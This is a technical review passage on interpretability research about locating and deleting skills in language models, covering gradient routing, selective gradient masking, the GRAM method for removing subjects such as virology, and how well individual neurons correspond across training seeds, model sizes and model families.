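Developers can't control where ordinary training puts a skill. Even in mixture-of-experts models, whose neurons are already divided into groups, a causal test may show that skills are not cleanly separated between the groups. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested Cohere's 218-billion-parameter model Command A+, using an analysis plan fixed in advance, and reports that the apparent modularity of the model's experts "mostly dissolves".

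Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, by AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, deliberately separates skills into four modules, but only after pretraining. The drop in scores after ablating one module doesn't show how long the skill would take to return. The pretrained model already had all of its skills before it was divided, so the remaining modules may retain enough of the lost skill to relearn it quickly. Researchers could test this by deleting one module, retraining the rest on its specialty, and comparing the time this takes with the time needed by a model that had never learned the skill.

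### Gradient routing

A developer can also control where a model learns a subject during pretraining. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by blocking some of the gradients that adjust the weights. For a neuron with activation a, they replace a with

m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a, but backpropagation treats it as a constant. The sum always equals a, so the model's prediction doesn't change. The gradient, however, is multiplied by m. If m is 1, the neuron learns from this token as usual. If m is 0, this token sends no learning signal back through the neuron. By choosing m according to the text, the developer decides which neurons learn from what.

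In their first test of removal, Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees. These forest stories made up 20% of the data. The researchers added neurons to some layers. They then reduced or blocked learning in the original neurons of those layers when the model trained on selected tokens from the forest stories. After training, they deleted the added neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage. They then retrained the model on 64 forest stories to see whether the ability would return.

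Cloud and colleagues found that data filtering resisted retraining best when every forest story was labelled. Gradient routing did no better than RMU once they allowed for the general harm that routing had done to the model. RMU is an unlearning method that corrupts a trained model's internal representations of a subject, and retraining reversed most of its effect.

When some forest stories had no label, gradient routing removed more of the ability than any other method, including filtering, both before and after retraining. A filtered model learns about forests from every story that the filter misses. With routing, the extra neurons already help to predict such a story, so the model makes smaller errors on it and the other neurons learn less about forests from it. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and this effect grew with the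 amount of text they routed.

They also tried gradient routing on a 0.7-billion-parameter model, using 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They routed only 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", wherever these occurred. The table shows how much the loss rose from its level before the deletion.

| | Virology text | General text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right after deleting the 640 neurons | +1.69 | +1.94 |
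| After 32 steps on general text and 20 on virology | +0.18 | +0.03 |

The deletion harmed performance on general text more than on virology, so it wasn't selective for virology. A selective effect appeared only after further training, which restored performance on general text almost completely but on virology less fully. Even then, the 0.18 increase in loss corresponds to a rise of only 20% in perplexity. The virology retraining used just two examples, so these results don't show how long the rest of the ability would take to return.

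### Keeping the rest of the model from learning

The original method blocks the gradient at a neuron's activation, but Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the neuron's outgoing weights still learn, because the gradient reaches them first. Their version, Selective Gradient Masking, calculates all the gradients normally, then sets those for the general-purpose weights to zero whenever the text is about the subject to remove. Only a dedicated set of neurons and attention heads learns from that text. They switch this set off for some of the other text so that the model learns to work without it.

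They used this method to confine biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, and compared it with two kinds of filtering. Weak filtering left out articles that a classifier labelled as biology. Strict filtering also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. When the models were matched on performance in other subjects, theirs was worse at biology than either filtered model. Its errors rose across biology text, not just on a few words.

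The relearning test ran until each model was as good at biology as one trained on everything:

| Method | Biology text needed to relearn |
| --- | --- |
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filtering | 85 million tokens |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million tokens |
| Strict filtering | 92 million tokens |

This is the best evidence so far that deleting part of a model can remove knowledge in a lasting way. After the deletion, relearning biology took as much text as teaching it to a model that had not been trained on articles about biology or the three related subjects. The method required about 6% more computation to reach the same performance on general knowledge. However, the model is tiny by current standards, and predicting encyclopedia text is a limited test of biology knowledge.

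Experiments on leakage give some reason to expect similar results in larger models. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 8 to 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. In the larger models, less of what they learned from unlabelled Spanish stories leaked outside the neurons and attention heads dedicated to Spanish.

### One model with several removable subjects

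*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module of extra neurons to every layer for each subject. On virology text, for example, the general neurons and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. Training on that text always updates the module but updates the general weights only some of the time. On general text, training occasionally switches on a random module so that the model learns to work with or without it.

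The compute ratio compares a model's performance with that of a baseline, an ordinary model trained on everything. Suppose the baseline trains for 100,000 steps. If another model is as good at virology as the baseline was after 40,000 steps, its compute ratio for virology is 0.4.

In a 26-million-parameter GRAM model trained on children's stories, four of the 48 topics had their own modules. With only the "Alien Encounters" module on, GRAM scored 0.99 on alien stories, as did a filtered model trained without the other three topics. On "A Deadline or Time Limit", whose module was off, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered model 0.65. General performance was 0.94 for GRAM and 0.96 for the filtered model.

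Even the filtered model had much of the ability that filtering was meant to prevent. It had never seen a story from the deadline category, yet it predicted such stories as well as the baseline did 65% of the way through training, because it learned most of what it needed from the other stories. The remaining gap in loss is also smaller than the compute ratio suggests. If each doubling of training lowers the loss by 5%, a model with a ratio of 0.61 has a loss less than 4% above the baseline's.

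The more realistic test used an 800-million-parameter model, 16 billion tokens of general text, and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module had a tenth as many neurons per layer as the general part. Deleting modules removed knowledge of the subjects nearly as effectively as filtering did, and performance on general text stayed close to the baseline's.

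Roland and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens of a removed subject. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while the model treated with MaxEnt, an unlearning method, recovered nearly to the baseline's level. But half a million tokens is about an eightieth of the text on each subject in the training data, and the researchers expect that a determined attacker with much more could partly restore a subject even in a filtered model. Unlike the Wikipedia experiment, this test didn't measure how much text full recovery would take.

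Another method did as well as GRAM when all the text had labels. It trains a model on filtered data and then adds each subject in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that the developer can detach. When Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels at random, GRAM isolated the subjects much better than either LoRA or filtering. Partial labeling is probably the more important case, because nobody can label every dangerous passage in a large model's training data. But a real classifier would be more likely to miss the same kinds of passage every time, and Roland and colleagues leave open how well GRAM would work in that case.

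As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, those with virology removed fell further behind the baseline in compute ratio, and fine-tuning restored less of the difference. In absolute terms, though, the larger models still predicted virology text better than the smaller ones. This absolute performance matters more for preventing misuse, because an attacker needs a model with enough knowledge of virology, however it compares with the baseline.

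Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predict text, so it is unknown how much such a model could help an attacker. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* lists this among its limitations and says the company hasn't applied GRAM to any of its Claude models. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. For example, a virology module can hold only what the rest of the model hasn't already learned from ordinary biology.

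## Consistency across random seeds, model sizes and model families

If a developer has found the neurons behind a skill in one model, it would save a lot of work if the result also applied to the next one. Two models could be the same in several respects:

- *Index.* Neuron 1,935 in a given layer does the same job in both models.
- *Activations.* For a neuron in one model, some neuron in the other is active on the same text, whatever its number.
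- *Effect.* Some neuron in the other model changes the output in the same way, for example by making plural verbs more likely.
- *Pattern of sharing between tasks.* If addition and computer code share many neurons in one model, they also share many in the other. This can be true even if no single neuron has a counterpart.

Neurons with the same function can't be expected to have the same index in separately trained models. Reordering a layer's neurons doesn't change its output, so the position where each function ends up depends on the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting weights and often the order of its training data.

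Rotating all the vectors in the residual stream, and adjusting the weights that read and write them, leaves the computation essentially unchanged. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that models trained from two seeds learn the same features only up to such a rotation, so their directions match only after the two models are aligned. Feed-forward neurons can't be rotated this way, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Looking for matching neurons therefore makes more sense than looking for matching entries of the residual stream.

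The 2022 skill-neuron experiments used five soft prompts with different random seeds, but all on the same copy of RoBERTa. Testing whether skill neurons are consistent across training seeds would require training another copy of the model with a new seed.

### Matching neurons by their activations

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared models that differ only in their training seed. They used five copies of GPT2-small and five of GPT2-medium, with some further experiments on Pythia-160M, and ran each copy on the same 100 million tokens. For every neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy with the most strongly correlated activations.

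With tens of thousands of candidates, the best correlation will be well above zero even if no neuron has a real counterpart. They therefore repeated the search after replacing each layer's neurons with random mixtures of those neurons. The difference is the excess correlation:

ϱᵢ = (1/|M|) Σₘ ( maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ )

Here M is the set of other copies, ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between neuron i and neuron j of copy m, and ρ̄ᵢⱼ is the correlation between neuron i and the j-th random mixture. Suppose a neuron's best matches in four other copies have correlations of 0.82, 0.74, 0.78 and 0.86, which average 0.80, and its best matches among the mixtures average 0.25. Its excess correlation is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55.

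Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if this number is above 0.5, a cutoff they acknowledge is arbitrary. In GPT2-medium, 1.23% of neurons are universal, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small. A universal neuron usually has a counterpart in every copy, since the correlations for its best and worst matches across the four copies differ by only about 0.1. But the counterparts aren't duplicates, because a correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variance in activation unexplained.

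Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons. That would explain the difference between the two GPT-2 sizes, but not the result for Pythia-160M, which has the same number of neurons as GPT2-small but less than a third of its share of universal neurons. Differences in training or architecture must also matter.

The copies can learn the same things even when the percentages are low. If one model uses a single neuron for plural nouns and another uses two together, both of those two might miss the cutoff. The method finds only information that each model stores in a single neuron.

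### What universal neurons do

Gurnee and colleagues sorted the universal neurons with several hundred automatic tests. The most common kind responds to a particular word or word fragment and is found mainly in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responds to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Other neurons respond to the previous token, to the position in the text, to grammatical features such as negation and plurals, or to a subject such as medicine or places in Canada.

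Some neurons are easier to describe by their effect. One raises the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and another lowers the probability of an opening parenthesis. A few raise or lower the model's confidence in its prediction without changing which word is most likely, and some effectively switch off an attention head.

None of these is a skill, meaning an ability to do a kind of task. A neuron for plurals presumably helps with grammar, and a neuron for medical text with medical questions, but many skills could use either one. The families include no neuron for judging sentiment or adding numbers. That isn't strong evidence that such neurons differ between seeds, because the tests covered properties of words, grammar and topics and would probably have missed them.

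The proportion of neurons with a given effect at each depth can also be quite stable across models, even when few individual neurons activate similarly. About 99% of the neurons in GPT2-medium lack a close counterpart in the other four copies of the model. Yet in all five copies, neurons that promote a specific set of words become more common after the middle of the network, and neurons that suppress such sets become much more common near the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

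### When universal neurons appear

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training, using a smaller sample of 5 million tokens. The table gives the percentage of neurons that were universal after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 of the 400,000 training steps.

| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
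| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most universal neurons therefore exist by the first quarter of training. The count depends far more on the cutoff than on the amount of training, since lowering the cutoff from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the count by almost five. The 5.71% is not directly comparable with the earlier 4.16%, because Nandan and colleagues compared the reference model with one other copy at a time, while Gurnee and colleagues averaged over all the other copies.

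More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the lower-middle layers. Some of the turnover may just be neurons with an excess correlation near 0.5 crossing that threshold.

Setting the universal neurons to zero raised the model's loss and changed its predictions much more than setting non-universal neurons to zero. The effect was largest in the first layer, which makes sense if many of the neurons there identify words. But the comparison is hard to interpret because Nandan and colleagues don't give the size of the control group. They describe it as all non-universal neurons, which would be about 94% of the total, and report that ablating them had little effect. It's very unlikely that a model could lose that much of its feed-forward layers and barely change, so the control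 group was probably smaller. Gurnee and colleagues also report that universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights, so a fair control would use non-universal neurons with equally large weights. The experiment measured only general text prediction, so it doesn't show whether any particular skill depends on universal neurons.

### One skill in ten training runs

The closest thing to a test of whether task-specific neurons are consistent across random seeds is a study of subject-verb agreement. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested ten seeds of Pythia-410M and one copy of Pythia-1B on sentences with a distracting noun between subject and verb, such as "The key to the cabinet", which should continue with "is".

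At each checkpoint, they ranked the neurons at the subject word by attribution score and looked for the smallest set from the top of the ranking that passed two tests. Setting the neurons' activations to their averages had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing them with the activations from the sentence with "keys" had to move the preference at least halfway towards "are".

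All ten seeds learned agreement within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, with a median accuracy of 96.9%. After that, accuracy changed little, but in most seeds the set of neurons shrank until about halfway through training. In two seeds the set later grew sharply, starting at the points where training loss suddenly jumped.

Within a single run, most of the agreement neurons stayed in the set. Yao and colleagues found that, in the median seed, the neurons present at every checkpoint after step 8,000 made up 85% of the smallest set at any of those checkpoints. The attention heads that carry information from subject to verb were less stable. No model had the same three leading heads at the end of training as at step 2,000. In Pythia-1B, many of the agreement neurons stayed important while the main route moved from a head in layer 15 to one in layer 13.

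In all ten seeds, therefore, grammatical agreement depends heavily on a fairly small set of neurons, and in most of them the set shrinks with training. Yao and colleagues compare the sizes of these sets between seeds, not the neurons in them. We don't know whether plural detectors in different seeds have matching activations, or whether the sets affect other skills equally.

Attention heads are also only partly consistent across seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found that the large-scale structure was much the same across four seeds, but one seed went through a distinctive developmental stage that was absent from two of the others.

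### Larger models

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) matched neurons between models from different families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5) with up to 30 billion parameters. They call two neurons Rosetta neurons if each is the other's most strongly correlated neuron in the opposite model. They set no minimum correlation, so their counts can't be compared with those based on the 0.5 cutoff.

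They paired models of similar size and found that the number of matches follows a power law,

matches = c × (number of neurons)^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many matches, and the matched share falls by four-fifths. Untrained models had few matches and no such trend. This supports the suggestion that larger models have a smaller share of universal neurons, although by Gurnee and colleagues' measure even the number was lower in GPT2-medium than in GPT2-small.

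Matched neurons in larger models were also more specialized. In small Pythia models, the passages that activated them most strongly came from many kinds of text, while in larger ones code and mathematics were increasingly overrepresented. One neuron in Pythia-6.9B, which has a counterpart in OPT, responds to JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used its activation alone to pick out JavaScript from functions in several languages, with an F1 score of 0.98. An unmatched neuron that had also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06.

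The JavaScript neuron is therefore a good example of a selective unit found in two model families. But it is only one neuron, and it was chosen because it responded to JavaScript. The experiment used it to sort text, and nobody removed it to see whether the model could still write JavaScript.

Dravid and colleagues explain the trend through superposition. They propose that in larger models, more of the important features have their own neurons, while a growing number of rarer features share neurons in ways that differ from model to model. The data fit this explanation, but the main measure of selectivity they use in language models is whether a neuron's outgoing weights favour a small set of words. A neuron with one clear function that doesn't involve promoting particular words would count as unselective.

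### Neurons for "who did what"

Even if models of different sizes have similar neurons, those neurons may not matter equally. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four models from scratch, with 0.4 to 57 million non-embedding parameters. They looked for neurons whose activations separate semantic roles, such as the agent (who did something) and the time (when it happened). They then set those neurons' weights to zero, fine-tuned the model to answer questions about sentences, and tested it on questions about the same role.

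| Parameters | Agent score, intact | Agent neurons removed | Time score, intact | Time neurons removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 million | 2.9% | 0.0% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 3.2 million | 13.4% | 11.5% | 14.7% | 9.8% |
| 18.9 million | 12.5% | 14.4% | 24.4% | 22.0% |
| 56.7 million | 9.6% | 24.0% | 12.2% | 7.3% |

Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that agent neurons help small models and interfere in larger ones, while time neurons help at every size. The table is very weak evidence for this. Each result comes from a single fine-tuning run, and the intact models could hardly do the task in this experiment, although the largest scored 65.8% when fully fine-tuned in the main experiment. The test sets also seem to have been tiny, because all the scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 104 agent questions and 41 time questions. A 2.4-point drop on the time questions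 is therefore one question. Only the rise from 9.6% to 24.0% amounts to more than a question or two, and another run might not reproduce it.

Their experiments on existing models are more convincing. They trained a small classifier on top of the frozen model, removed the neurons, and tested again without further training. Removing agent neurons lowered the agent score by 9.4 points in GPT-2 small but only 0.8 in GPT-2 medium. In Pythia, the score changed by −8.3 points at 70 million parameters, −1.5 at 160 million and +0.5 (±1.5) at 410 million. Removing random neurons had almost no effect. Each result is an average over five seeds, but for GPT-2 these must be seeds of the classifier, because OpenAI released only one copy of each model.

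The effect weakens with size in both families, but these results don't show it reversing. Part of the weakening may come from the method, which selects at most 20 neurons per layer for all roles together. That is up to 1% of a layer in Pythia-70M but only 0.5% in Pythia-410M. Larger models also tend to use more neurons for each token, so removing the same number may have less effect. Removing the time neurons lowered performance by half a point in GPT-2 small and 3.9 points in GPT-2 medium, the opposite of the trend for agents.

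A developer therefore can't assume that a deletion that works in a small model will work in a large one. To find out whether the skill has spread out, researchers would have to remove increasing shares of the neurons in each model and compare the shares that produce the same loss.

### Fine-tuned copies of one model

Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so a neuron in the original model can be compared directly with the neuron at the same index in the tuned copy. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison between Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a related model fine-tuned for medicine, to check an earlier claim that a very small set of neurons predicts when a model will give a false answer.

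Researchers had each model answer every question ten times and kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the activations of all 348,160 neurons, with a penalty that drives most of the classifier's weights to exactly zero. The neurons with nonzero weights are the "hallucination neurons". Gemma had nine for general trivia, eight for biomedical questions and four for a set of web questions.

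The classifiers worked well on the biomedical questions and less well on the others, but the selected neurons varied. No neuron appeared on all three of Gemma's lists. The biomedical list shared four neurons with the trivia list from a repeat run (Jaccard index 0.29). Gemma's trivia list and MedGemma's biomedical list shared three (0.23). Two lists this short would almost never share even one neuron by chance.

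Cavus and colleagues changed both the model and the questions in that last comparison, so it doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Changing the questions alone lowered the index to 0.29, which suggests that fine-tuning made little further difference, but the evidence is weak because only three or four neurons were shared.

The selection wasn't stable even within one model. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the same data and repeated the search, the lists of selected neurons had an average Jaccard index of 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the dataset. This was because 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with neurons that the classifier had left out. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty keeps only one, and a small change in the data can change which one. Any comparison between two models needs this kind of baseline, because the lists can differ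 even when the model is the same.

Ablation didn't establish that these neurons are special either. Switching off Gemma's nine trivia neurons lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, but switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so the choice of neurons accounts for about one point of the drop. The paper's significance test compares the ablated model with the intact one, not with the randomly ablated one.

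*Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) identified neurons that influence whether a model repeats a memorized answer or works one out. The model had been fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter, but the neurons were mainly in the pretrained model underneath. If their role comes from pretraining, the same neurons should still work after the adapter is retrained from a new starting point, and they did. On one inference task, intervening on them turned 62.5% of memorized answers into generalized ones, while intervening on random neurons turned none. But both adapters used the same pretrained weights, so this test is closer to changing the prompt seed than the training seed.

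### Different families

Models from different families differ in size, training data and often vocabulary, so matching their neurons one by one is hard. Han and colleagues instead compared how tasks share neurons within each model. For each of their six large models, they counted the top neurons that each pair of tasks shares. They then measured how similarly two models rank the pairs using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between models was 0.70.

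If one model shares more neurons between addition and logic than between grammar and physics, the same will be true in another model about 85% of the time. Some of this consistency comes from the four domains. If every same-domain pair of tasks ranked above every cross-domain pair in all the models, but the order was otherwise random, τ would be about 0.40. So the rankings must also match in finer details, such as which formal tasks are closest to one another.

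Some of those details are unsurprising, since adding two numbers and adding three should use some of the same neurons in any model. All six models also received the same prompts, but the weaker pattern in GPT-2 small suggests that the prompts don't explain all of the agreement.

The effects of ablation were a little less consistent, with an average τ of 0.59. How strongly domains were separated also varied between models. The overlap between tasks in the same domain, measured by the Jaccard index, was 3.5 times the overlap between tasks in different domains in Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 5.9 times in OLMo-2-32B. This ratio fell with size in Qwen2.5, from 4.8 at 32 billion parameters to 4.1 at 72 billion, but rose in Mistral, from 3.5 at 24 billion to 4.3 at 123 billion.

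Models that show the same general pattern can still differ on a particular pair of skills. Removing Python units lowered JavaScript performance by 78% in a Llama model but by only 1% in a Qwen model.

### What a developer could reuse

The pattern of which tasks share neurons has been the most consistent feature across models so far, at least for broad domains in large models. This is also the weakest form of consistency, because two models can show the same pattern even if none of their neurons correspond. Individual neurons are much less consistent. A few percent have close counterparts in models trained from other seeds, mostly neurons for words, grammar and topics, and a neuron's index is useful only within a model and its fine-tuned copies. A developer can therefore expect to reuse a search method and a rough map of which skills are likely to be impaired together, but has to find the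 neurons and measure the damage to other skills again for each newly trained model.

None of these studies takes the neurons for a skill in one training run, finds their counterparts in another, and removes those counterparts. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides suitable models for this test, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. A researcher could rank the neurons for agreement in one seed, use activations on ordinary text to find the best match for each in the other nine, and ablate the matches. If that did as much damage to agreement as ablating the neurons found by a fresh search in each seed, with no more harm to other skills, the neurons for agreement would be consistent in the strong sense. If it did no more damage than ablating random neurons of similar activity, the ten models would share the skill without any neuron-by-neuron correspondence detectable from activations.
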